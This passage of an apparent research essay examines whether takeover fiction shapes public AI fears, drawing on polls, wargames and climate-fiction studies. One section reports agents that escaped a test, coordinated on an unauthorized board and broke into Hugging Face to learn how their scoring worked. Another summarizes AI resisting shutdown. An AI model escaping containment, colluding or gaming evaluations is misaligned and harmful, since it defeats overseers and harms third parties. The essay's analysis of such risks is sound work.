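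When research was public, the companies almost always ended up in a race. They spent much time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their effort into more powerful systems and hurried to add the missing safety work near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with the most advanced AI the option to delay its release, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

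In at least 25 of the games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They knew the arguments against racing but still raced once they had a rival and a deadline, so ignorance can't explain why they did it.

Governments did little better. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies automated jobs on a large scale. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity broke the agreement. The side losing the race often attacked the side winning it. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 in the game, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

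Nobody wrote these plots or had to play a villain. Players know why their own team cut a corner, and can learn afterwards why the others did too. Critch can only assert such reasons in his four versions. The game suits competition between a few large rivals especially well, for the same reason that a playwright could put the heads of the AI companies on one stage. It isn't much help with gradual disempowerment, because it ends when the most advanced AI arrives, usually with a dice roll to decide whether that AI is safe.

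Some of the games ended well. In almost every one, somebody championed safety. Players sometimes paused research before it reached the most advanced systems, which often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The researchers came to believe that information and lobbying aren't enough, and that somebody has to change the incentives.

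However, the sessions are weak evidence about the real world. The designers deliberately wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the finding that governments fall behind partly reflects the rules. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected at the time. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and relied on memory and some reports to clients for the rest. Most players were young, well educated and fairly affluent Europeans and North Americans, so China's apparent good sense in many games may reflect the players more than China. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

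The stakes were also imaginary. A game lasted under five hours on average, and players faced no real consequences for destroying the world. Real executives might be more careful. Anthropic delayed for six weeks, which no team appeared to do in 43 games, but each turn in the game lasts two years, so nobody would have noticed a delay that short.

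## Has the shortage pushed public concern toward takeover?

More people have seen *The Terminator* than have played *Intelligence Rising*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up the film when he talked to a reporter about AI in October 2026. He recalled that the robots came back and killed everybody, and said "people relate to that". But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he pictures running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

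His answer doesn't fit a plausible argument about fiction, that audiences may have learned to fear the wrong thing because takeover stories are common and stories of drift are rare. The argument depends on the public worrying too much about takeover compared with drift, and on fiction being the reason. Either could be true without the other. People might fear a takeover because of the news, or films might frighten people who still worry more about their jobs.

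### Worries from a list

American pollsters have worded their questions about AI risks very differently. YouGov (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) publish their exact questions. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) and Futurism each report part of an earlier Ipsos poll, and TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a Politico poll. The magazine The Argument surveyed registered voters, while the others surveyed adults.

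| Worry | What people agreed with | Share | Survey and number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI will decrease the number of US jobs | 64% | YouGov, March–April 2026 (1,099) |
| Jobs | There is a high risk that AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 (2,545) |
| Misinformation | AI's impact on the accuracy of online news will be negative | 51% | Annenberg, June–July 2026 (1,320) |
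| Misinformation | They worry that people could use AI to stir up political chaos | 77% | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 (4,446) |
| Human skills | AI's impact on education and skill development will be negative | 40% | Annenberg, June–July 2026 (1,320) |
| Human skills | There is a high risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 (2,545) |
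| Loss of control | AI will have consequences beyond our control | 67% | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 (4,446) |
| Extinction | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 (3,008) |
| Extinction | There is a high risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 (2,545) |
| Extinction | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico, September 2026 (2,064) |

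The ABC poll allows the fairest comparison because it used the same scale for several risks. About twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs, or to people's ability to make their own decisions, as saw a high risk of extinction. The most common worry, at 73%, was that AI would hack secure computer systems. (Ipsos put several questions to only half the sample, which raises the margin of error from 2 points to 2.8.)

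The extinction figures probably vary more than people's opinions do. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The first two groups total 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) got its majority by including the moderate group. Wording can raise the number further. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) has "could" in its title, and someone who puts the chance at 1% can agree that AI could threaten human survival.

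Poll results on jobs vary less. In Annenberg's survey, 58% expected a negative impact on employment. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten expect AI to cut jobs, and Gallup found that 79% think it will reduce the number of US jobs.

Fear of extinction isn't quite the same as fear of takeover either, since a person could use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. In September, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

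The public's main AI villain, if it has one, may be the executive rather than the machine, as in Hollywood's films of 2026. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78% of respondents thought AI companies and developers were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought they were trying to gain more power for themselves. Fewer, 68%, thought they were trying to make tasks easier.

Some survey questions can't separate fear of takeover from fear of drift. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the survey, which covered 2,000 adults. Someone who expected killer robots and someone who expected elections to slowly decline could both have agreed.

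The options a poll offers also influence which worry ranks first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss.

For another study, Clearer Thinking made its list of 16 concerns by searching the internet for worries people had expressed and adding some its researchers had heard. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Building the list this way is sensible, but it favors worries people can already name. Somebody uneasy about the insurance clerk's office may never have posted about it, because there is no familiar phrase for what is wrong there.

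### Worries in people's own words

An open-ended question avoids this problem because people have to think of the danger themselves. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. It asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common answer was that AI erodes human abilities and connections.

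New Space Economy reports that 27% of this group mentioned a loss of abilities and connections, 18% the accuracy of information, and 17% a loss of human control. Since the group is 57% of the public, about 15% of all adults thought first of lost abilities and connections, and about 10% of lost control. Some of that 10% may have been thinking of *The Terminator*, but others may have meant that nobody is in charge of how companies use AI.

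Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* also collected answers in people's own words, in which job loss came first and the erosion of truth second. One woman described AI as "a can of worms we've opened that we can't close", and expected mass layoffs, then greater wealth for the rich while the bottom half sinks lower. Her four-sentence answer describes a gradual decline without a scheming machine.

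Lists seem to make extinction look more prominent than it is in people's minds, because a person can tick every danger. The Argument also asked voters for their two most important political issues, and only 6% chose AI. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction from AI was likely left AI out of their top two, and these people made up a quarter of all voters. Lakshya Jain, who discussed the results for the magazine, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

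This comparison has weaknesses. Pew asked its open question more than a year before the latest polls, and opinion may have changed since. People also tend to answer open questions with whatever is easiest to put into words, and someone who fears something strange may give a more ordinary answer to avoid sounding foolish. Still, if films had made takeover the public's leading fear, more people should have mentioned it unprompted.

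### Is fear for jobs the same as fear of disempowerment?

Most of these questions cover only parts of gradual disempowerment, so the results are only weak evidence that the public already worries about it more than takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that jobs matter partly because they give people influence over companies and governments, but a trucker can dread losing his job without expecting his vote to count for less afterwards.

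YouGov's survey asked people how they expect AI's abilities in ten years to compare with those of professionals who do the same work.

| Task | AI better than professionals now | AI better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Writing legislation | 12% | 17% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but few expect it to do better than legislators, judges or managers, even in ten years. They may imagine machines replacing truck drivers and clerks while people keep running the institutions. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to be better than people. A ministry could let AI draft laws because it is cheaper or faster, as the insurer did with claims.

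Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers institutional decisions such as who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make such decisions alone, and about half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wouldn't use AI for them at all. These answers show what people want rather than what they expect, and someone who firmly opposes automated parole decisions may not expect budget pressure to bring them in.

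Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers research, says people adopt AI "because it is useful, convenient or expected of us". Others' expectations could keep someone using AI even if she would prefer not to, and this pressure causes much of the drift.

The public also worries about losing human abilities, which is another part of disempowerment. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, an Anthropic survey found that 64% worried about jobs, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Elon University's *Poll* found the public considerably more pessimistic than experts about AI's effect on curiosity, creativity and decision-making, although the public also answered "don't know" more often. These results make it hard to argue that, at least on skills, people worry too little because no film has warned them.

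A few people also describe how competitive pressure erodes oversight. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she couldn't understand the reasoning about China that "they're doing it, so we have to do it." In the poll she answered, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

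None of this shows how people would react to the full argument, in which lost jobs, weaker skills and less responsive governments reinforce one another. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It reports how 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios in seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. The ratings can be used to compare, say, economic harm with existential catastrophe, but no class covers a loss of influence that spreads across the economy, culture and the state together. No published survey seems to have described both a takeover and gradual disempowerment and asked which worries people more.

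### How much fear of takeover would be too much?

Even a survey like that couldn't show that people worry *too* much without some estimate of the real danger. Experts are an obvious source for that estimate, but they disagree. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Random selection would have given each risk about 12.5%.

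Next came power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and, tied at 21.6%, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities. The list doesn't much resemble *The Terminator*, but the risks aren't all structural, because people could use AI to centralize power on purpose. The five-year limit also pushes slow dangers down the list, since gradual disempowerment could be the greater threat this century and still be a low priority before 2030.

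The experts ranked overreliance on AI and unsafe use eighth among their top concerns, but only 20th when experts in each risk rated severity. So a member of the public who worries a lot about overreliance could be close to the experts or far from them, depending on which question the experts were asked.

Some experts think the public misunderstands AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent gave as the top misconception about catastrophic risk "that it stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society". Another thought the most pressing current risk was unethical corporations, not an evil AI. These are individual replies chosen for publication, and an expert's impression of what other people believe isn't evidence that they believe it. The polls suggest that many people agree with both respondents.

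### Do killer robot films make people fear killer robots?

In a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the other claim, that fiction causes the fear. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

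Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain on Good Authority. They asked people which of a set of hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in a question affected people's answers.

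Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

Carpenter had found much the same in an earlier survey, where support for a ban didn't depend on whether the question mentioned a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or used more neutral words. She concluded that campaigners were channeling a fear people already had.

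This is good evidence that a scary label doesn't create the fear on its own, but weaker evidence about the effect of films. The experiment compared people who had just been thinking about killer robot films with people who hadn't, and both groups had spent their lives in a country where *The Terminator* is widely known. If decades of films had made both groups more afraid, their answers would still have been similar. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

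The result for fans has a different problem, because the researchers couldn't control how much science fiction people had watched over their lives. The films may have made the fans wary, or people who already worry about machines may enjoy films about them. The same doubt applies to newer research by Brewer and colleagues and by Nader and colleagues, who both found in 2022 that watching science fiction predicts people's attitudes toward AI.

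One experiment avoids that doubt by using a real film. People watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a film without one. Those who saw the robot had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, and this was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. So a single film can change how people think about machines, but it won't necessarily make them more afraid, since many films present robots as friendly.

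The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It concludes that Americans largely see generative AI as having limited agency, which isn't what one would expect if they had learned about AI from the *Terminator* films. However, some of its questions measure trust as much as agency. Only 28.9% agreed that these systems can operate in the public's best interest, and the rest could include both people who think AI is too simple to care about the public and people who think it is hostile.

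Fiction could also influence the public indirectly, through people who decide what gets attention. Carpenter noticed that the term "killer robots" seemed to affect media coverage, even though it didn't affect opinion. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, she looked for fiction's influence among campaigners, whom she interviewed and observed at important events. An experiment on ordinary viewers would miss any such influence.

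### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

The argument about fiction also assumes that people can only worry about so much, so those who fear a takeover will worry less about drift. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim, often made by critics, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that people who encountered narratives about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

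If films work the same way, another takeover film might make viewers more afraid of a takeover without making Theusch any less worried about his job. It could still change how his worries rank. Suppose he rates his worry about job loss at 8 out of 10 and takeover at 5, and a film raises takeover to 9. He is as worried about his job as before, but takeover is now his top concern. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore evidence against the idea that takeover stories reduce other fears, but it doesn't rule out that they change the order.

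People can see biased or false AI output today, but gradual disempowerment is mostly a prediction, so it may compete with takeover for the attention people give to long-term AI risks. Someone who can focus on only one of these risks might worry about whichever is easier to picture.

Institutions have tighter limits than individuals, since a legislature has only so many days and a foundation only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiment does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms.

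*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that each step of that broader argument needs its own evidence. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The paper allows that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms. In that case, the distraction would come from lobbying and have little to do with the films.

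### When the news resembles a film

In the summer of 2026, a real incident gave people a reason besides films to fear AI slipping out of human control. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes how the agents had escaped a controlled test and how neither company knew at first.

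METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring software worked, more than to steal the answers.

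Fortune's headline on the reports by OpenAI, METR and others described a "rogue AI attack", and AFP's said that nearly 700 agents had coordinated it. Both are defensible, since the agents did escape their test and work together without permission. But "rogue" suggests a rebellion, and METR describes something closer to Christiano's story of factories that learn to satisfy their auditors. The agents were pursuing a score, and they broke into a real company to learn more about the score.

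Readers who imagine rebels will want to know how to stop them, while those who know about the score may also ask why the test rewarded what it did, why the isolation failed, and whether competing companies have time to check such things. Yet METR's account isn't especially reassuring, because hundreds of agents attacked somebody's computers together without needing a grudge or a plan to take over the world.

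Fear of extinction was widespread before the attack, so the news can't have caused all of it. The Argument's 27% came from a survey that ended on June 3. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a survey in late June, found that general concern had grown over the years. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* described a survey from October 2025.

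It is harder to tell how much the attack added. One can't compare The Argument's 27% with October's 33%, because the two polls used different wording and the earlier one covered only registered voters. Annenberg's survey can't provide a baseline for fears of takeover or extinction because it didn't cover them, although its timing was almost perfect. Interviewing ended on July 19, the day before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Annenberg had interviewed nearly the same people in the winter, and the share expecting AI's overall impact on the country to be negative was 42% then and 39.5% in the summer, which isn't a significant change.

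In September, an Anthropic researcher quit over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans had followed the news about companies wanting a slowdown by September 20. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society had risen from 36% in August to 39%, but a change that small could be chance in a survey of 1,277 people.

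So a pollster who found more fear of takeover that autumn couldn't attribute it to films without ruling out news coverage. Films may also affect how people interpret news of real events. Someone who grew up with *The Terminator* may read "rogue AI" and picture a robot with red eyes, while someone else pictures a computer fault. This could be the main way films matter, but none of these experiments tested it.

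### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could start with the two versions of the insurance film proposed earlier, one with a villain and one without. They could turn the villain version into a story of AI takeover, add a third film about an office with no AI, and randomly assign people to watch one of the three. The films would need the same actors, length and quality, so that viewers weren't just responding to the better film.

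Half of each group would then read an accurate account of the Hugging Face attack, and the other half an unrelated news story. If the takeover film frightened only the people who read about the attack, it would be influencing how they understood the news. If it frightened both halves equally, the fear would come from the film alone.

Viewers should write down what worries them about AI before they see any list. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants completed a writing task before and after reading briefing packets, and an AI system checked their writing for language that treats AI like a person. Researchers could use the same method on these answers to find out whether a villain on screen makes viewers write about AI as if it had wishes.

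After that, viewers would read plain descriptions of a takeover and of gradual disempowerment and rate how worried they are about each. They would separately rate their fears about jobs, skills and misinformation, which would show whether one fear had reduced another. They would also divide an imaginary budget among all these dangers, to show whether their priorities had changed.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two films on a yes-or-no question, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 viewers for each film, and more to find out whether the news changed a film's effect. They should also question everyone again some weeks later, because a film's persuasive effect may grow over time. *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, a paper on dystopian fiction and political attitudes, cites Appel and Richter (2007), titled *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives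 Increase over Time*.

Even this experiment would measure the effect of one more film on people who have already seen many, since there is no way to raise a control group without films like *The Terminator*. But the claim is about a shortage of stories of drift, so the version without a villain matters most. If viewers of the takeover film feared a takeover more, that would show that such films can frighten people, which few would find surprising. If viewers of the drift film ranked gradual disempowerment higher among their worries, and still did weeks later, the shortage would be a plausible reason why they had ranked it lower before.

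## Would more stories of drift help?

Suppose the drift film in that experiment worked, and viewers still worried more about gradual disempowerment weeks later. The benefit would depend on what they then wanted done. A story with a villain can end with an arrest, but the insurance story without one needs a remedy that reaches every insurer. One such remedy would be a law that gives every customer the right to have a person decide their claim. Because the law would bind all insurers, none would lose business to a rival by obeying it.

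The main case for telling more stories of drift is that they could lead viewers to consider remedies that change incentives and institutions, not just the person in charge. Tufekci's complaint about the lack of sociological stories is based on much the same idea.

### Agents or institutions?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related argument about academic papers. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risks from AI, those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, politics and the ownership of data centers. Most treated AI as a lone agent that simply becomes more capable. Bareis and colleagues want people to pay less attention to the worst that AI might do and more to how it is embedded in society. One of the few papers they praise, by Leggett, compares runaway AI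 to a corporate market machine whose only goal is a return on capital, which sounds a lot like Steinbeck's bank.

Bareis and colleagues don't discuss whether novelists should write about drift. They might dislike some of the resulting stories, since *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But its argument starts from wages, taxes and votes, roughly where they want such arguments to start. Their search terms, which included "rogue AI" and "human extinction", also made them likely to find papers about lone agents. They ran the search in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out.

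They think drama can help when it attracts attention and do harm when it distracts people from other problems, though Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in what individuals worry about.

An example from Bareis and colleagues weakens the link between villains and simple remedies. The Center for AI Safety, which warns about extinction from AI, helped draft a California bill called SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable for harm. Bareis and colleagues find its language alarmist, but these measures would have changed rules and incentives, and people who feared rogue AI had asked for them. The audience of a takeover story can likewise ask who let companies build the machine.

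### The case for *The Terminator*

Comparisons with *The Terminator* embarrass many people who warn about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug, who claims no expertise, thinks they should accept the comparison because the film gets two important things right: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

Critics of comparing AI risk to the Terminator films often object that a real AI wouldn't hate people. skluug replies that Skynet doesn't hate them either. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to get rid of whatever could stop it. The films are wrong about time travel, and they give people a fairly even fight against the machines.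 A fight against a far more intelligent AI wouldn't be even, so the real danger is worse than the one in the films. An advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave listeners confused or suspicious.

skluug also thinks films can win political support, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. People saw a comet hit Jupiter, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out a few years later, and efforts to prepare for asteroids gained lasting support from both American parties. The films may deserve less credit than the comet. An asteroid isn't a villain either, so the example is better evidence for sudden disasters than for scheming machines. Ord himself wasn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

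Another defense of takeover stories is that a takeover is more dangerous than drift because it is more likely or harder to undo. If an AI seized control within days, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, whereas people who lose influence slowly have years to notice. Those who consider drift a serious danger can reply that people may lose the power to correct it during those years, and that drift requires neither a scheming machine nor a sudden leap in ability. Bareis and colleagues cite Thorstad, who doubts such a leap because AI development will run into resource shortages and physical limits. But slower progress wouldn't rule out a takeover, and it would probably delay drift too.

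Much of this disagreement is about how well people correct slow mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 5% chance of happening and is always permanent, while serious drift has a 20% chance of happening.

| How often people manage to reverse drift | Chance of permanent loss through drift | Chance of permanent loss through takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times in ten | 2% | 5% |
| Three times in four | 5% | 5% |
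| Half the time | 10% | 5% |

Nobody has measured these numbers. Two people could agree on how likely each danger is and still want different films if only one trusts voters and legislators to reverse course in time. They might still agree on some remedies, since a rule that stops AI companies from cutting oversight to keep up with each other would help against both dangers.

### What a villain adds to a message

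A story with a villain might still be worth telling if it gets people to act. The closest evidence comes from *Virality* (Gehring and Grigoletto, 2025), which analyzed 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. Tweets that cast somebody as a hero, villain or victim spread further than comparable neutral ones, and casting a villain had the largest effect.

In their online experiments, however, a single message changed what people thought of the character but not whether they supported specific policies. People remembered the characters better, but not the facts. If the insurance film works the same way, viewers will remember the scheming founder and forget why the insurers were in such a hurry, which they would need to know to choose a remedy.

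Advocates also can't control whom people blame. An analysis of more than 800,000 American climate tweets, summarized on the economics site VoxEU, found that the government became a more common villain and corporations became more common heroes. Advocates who hope that anger at a villain will build support for regulation could end up with an audience angry at the regulator.

Heroes may matter more than villains for policy. Jones (2013), in *Cultural Characters and Climate Change*, gave about 1,500 Americans either a list of facts or one of three stories written for people with different cultural outlooks. The more readers liked the hero, the more risk they saw in climate change and the more they supported the hero's solutions. But Jones couldn't assign people to like the hero, and those who already worried about the climate may have found the hero more appealing. Policy stories are also expected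 to have a villain in his framework, so the experiment can't show what happens when a writer leaves the villain out. According to USA Today, another study Jones worked on found that a story that clashed with readers' outlook "might as well have been a list".

A British experiment with 903 adults suggests that it also helps if the hero means to address the problem. *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* compared protagonists who acted in environmentally friendly ways for different reasons. Readers supported climate policies more when the protagonist wanted to protect the environment than when the protagonist wanted status or better health. A writer could therefore drop the villain from the insurance story and keep a purposeful hero for the audience to like, such as a clerk who notices what is happening and campaigns for the law.

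### The ice age that came too fast

Roland Emmerich's film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) turned climate change into a sudden catastrophe, roughly as a takeover film might do with AI drift. In the film, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current, and a storm plunges the planet into a new ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, saw the trailers and realized the film would make a natural experiment. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), he surveyed Americans a week before the release and again four weeks later, with extra moviegoers in the second survey.

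In a later account of the study, titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, against 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age. He adjusted for age, politics and similar differences, but people choose which films to see. Big Think points out that *The Passion of the Christ* mostly attracted people who were already religious and strengthened their beliefs. Some of the 11-point gap could therefore have existed before anyone saw the film.

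The film gave people a distorted picture of a slow process, but Leiserowitz thinks it also corrected a misconception. Many Americans had thought of climate change as slow and steady, while recent research suggested that the climate can also change abruptly. He told Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* that viewers "did learn some important new ideas". In the magazine's view, the film was less accurate as a result.

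British viewers had a more mixed reaction. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich before and after they saw the film. Average concern about climate change rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale of 1 to 5. But people thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale of 1 to 8. In discussions a month later, some viewers said the film was so exaggerated that it seemed like fantasy. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly thinks *The Terminator* leads people to dismiss the real danger from AI as ridiculous.

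The film's villains are politicians who ignore the scientists, yet only 24% of the Norwich viewers held governments and world leaders responsible for climate change, while 67% thought everybody was responsible. So viewers don't always blame the people a film blames, at least when they already have views on the subject. Lowe and colleagues caution that blaming everybody can also be a way to avoid taking action.

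### How long does the effect last?

In Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction*, the literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson said that critics often claim climate stories will help solve climate change, and that researchers can test this claim. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) ran the first such experiment, reported in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*. They gave Americans one of two short stories: "The Tamarisk Hunter", a dystopia by Paolo Bacigalupi, or "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story by Helen Simpson. The readers were people whom pollsters class as "concerned" or "cautious" about the climate, which puts them in the middle of the range of opinion.

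Both stories had small positive effects. According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*, readers worried more, and they more often expected warming to harm them personally. A month later the effects were no longer statistically significant, so the researchers couldn't distinguish any remaining effect from chance. Appel and Richter's title, about persuasion growing over time, would suggest the opposite.

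Other studies found effects that faded, though at different speeds. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a randomized trial, with 1,014 participants, of a climate episode of *Madam Secretary*, an American political drama. The effects shrank but were often still present seven to ten days later, when the study ended. According to Skeptical Science, purchases of carbon offsets rose by 50% in areas that showed Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, but a year later there was little difference.

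Changes in feeling don't reliably lead to action either. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written for some as if by their own future child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. In Britain, however, *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* found that an animated story about a person who sets out to protect the environment could increase giving.

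Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues suspect that a novel would have a longer-lasting effect than a short story, and that a message sticks when people meet it repeatedly in different places. Audiences have been meeting *The Terminator* and stories like it for decades. One excellent film about an insurance office would therefore probably do little by itself, and shifting public concern toward drift would take a steady supply of such stories.

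### Would people just give up?

A story of drift could also make things worse. If nobody is in charge and every participant is replaceable, a viewer may reasonably conclude that nothing can be done. Steinbeck's tenant nearly reaches that conclusion before he remembers that men made the system and can change it.

Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, found that most of the climate novels people had read seemed to lead them to connect climate change with intensely negative emotions, which he thought might put them off doing anything about it. He concluded that awareness is only as valuable as the messages people receive about what works. According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on “The Influence of Climate Fiction”*, the readers were 161 Americans who were younger, more liberal and more worried about the climate than people who don't read such books. Other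 people might therefore react differently. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera... action?*, a study of the climate film *The Age of Stupid*, likewise stresses that people need to believe they can do something about a problem.

The Norwich survey includes some figures on resignation. Viewers answered just after watching a film in which much of the northern hemisphere freezes, and some gave more than one answer.

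| What viewers said they would do about climate change | Share |
|---|---|
| More than they already do | 43.9% |
| Some small things, such as driving less | 25.2% |
| They would like to act but don't know enough | 15.3% |
| They already do as much as they can | 11.3% |
| Nothing, because there is no point | 4.3% |
| Join an environmental group or lobby the government | 2.7% |

Few viewers gave up, though people leaving a cinema may want to sound public-spirited. The last row is more worrying for a story about drift. Most people thought of what they could do at home, which in the discussions a month later often meant recycling. Individual action does even less against competitive pressure. If one customer insists that a person decide her claim, her insurer can agree and keep automating everyone else's. Viewers of the insurance film may be more likely to change insurers and feel they have done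 their part than to despair.

None of these studies tested a story of drift without a remedy, so they can't show how much resignation such a story would cause. They still give writers a reason to include a remedy, though the ending doesn't have to be happy. The clerk could lose her campaign by two votes, and the audience would still learn that such a law was possible.

### From climate to AI

Climate change is the best comparison available because, like AI drift, it is slow, has many causes and comes from things people want, such as cheap travel. Some of the findings about climate stories probably apply to AI as well. People are likely to remember characters better than explanations whatever the subject, and the effect of a single story about AI will probably fade, as it does with a single story about the climate.

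The lesson of *The Day After Tomorrow* applies less well to AI. A sudden ice age is an exaggerated picture of climate change, but a takeover is a different danger from drift, and some researchers consider it the main one. Viewers could therefore watch a fairly accurate film about a takeover and still learn nothing about the insurance office.

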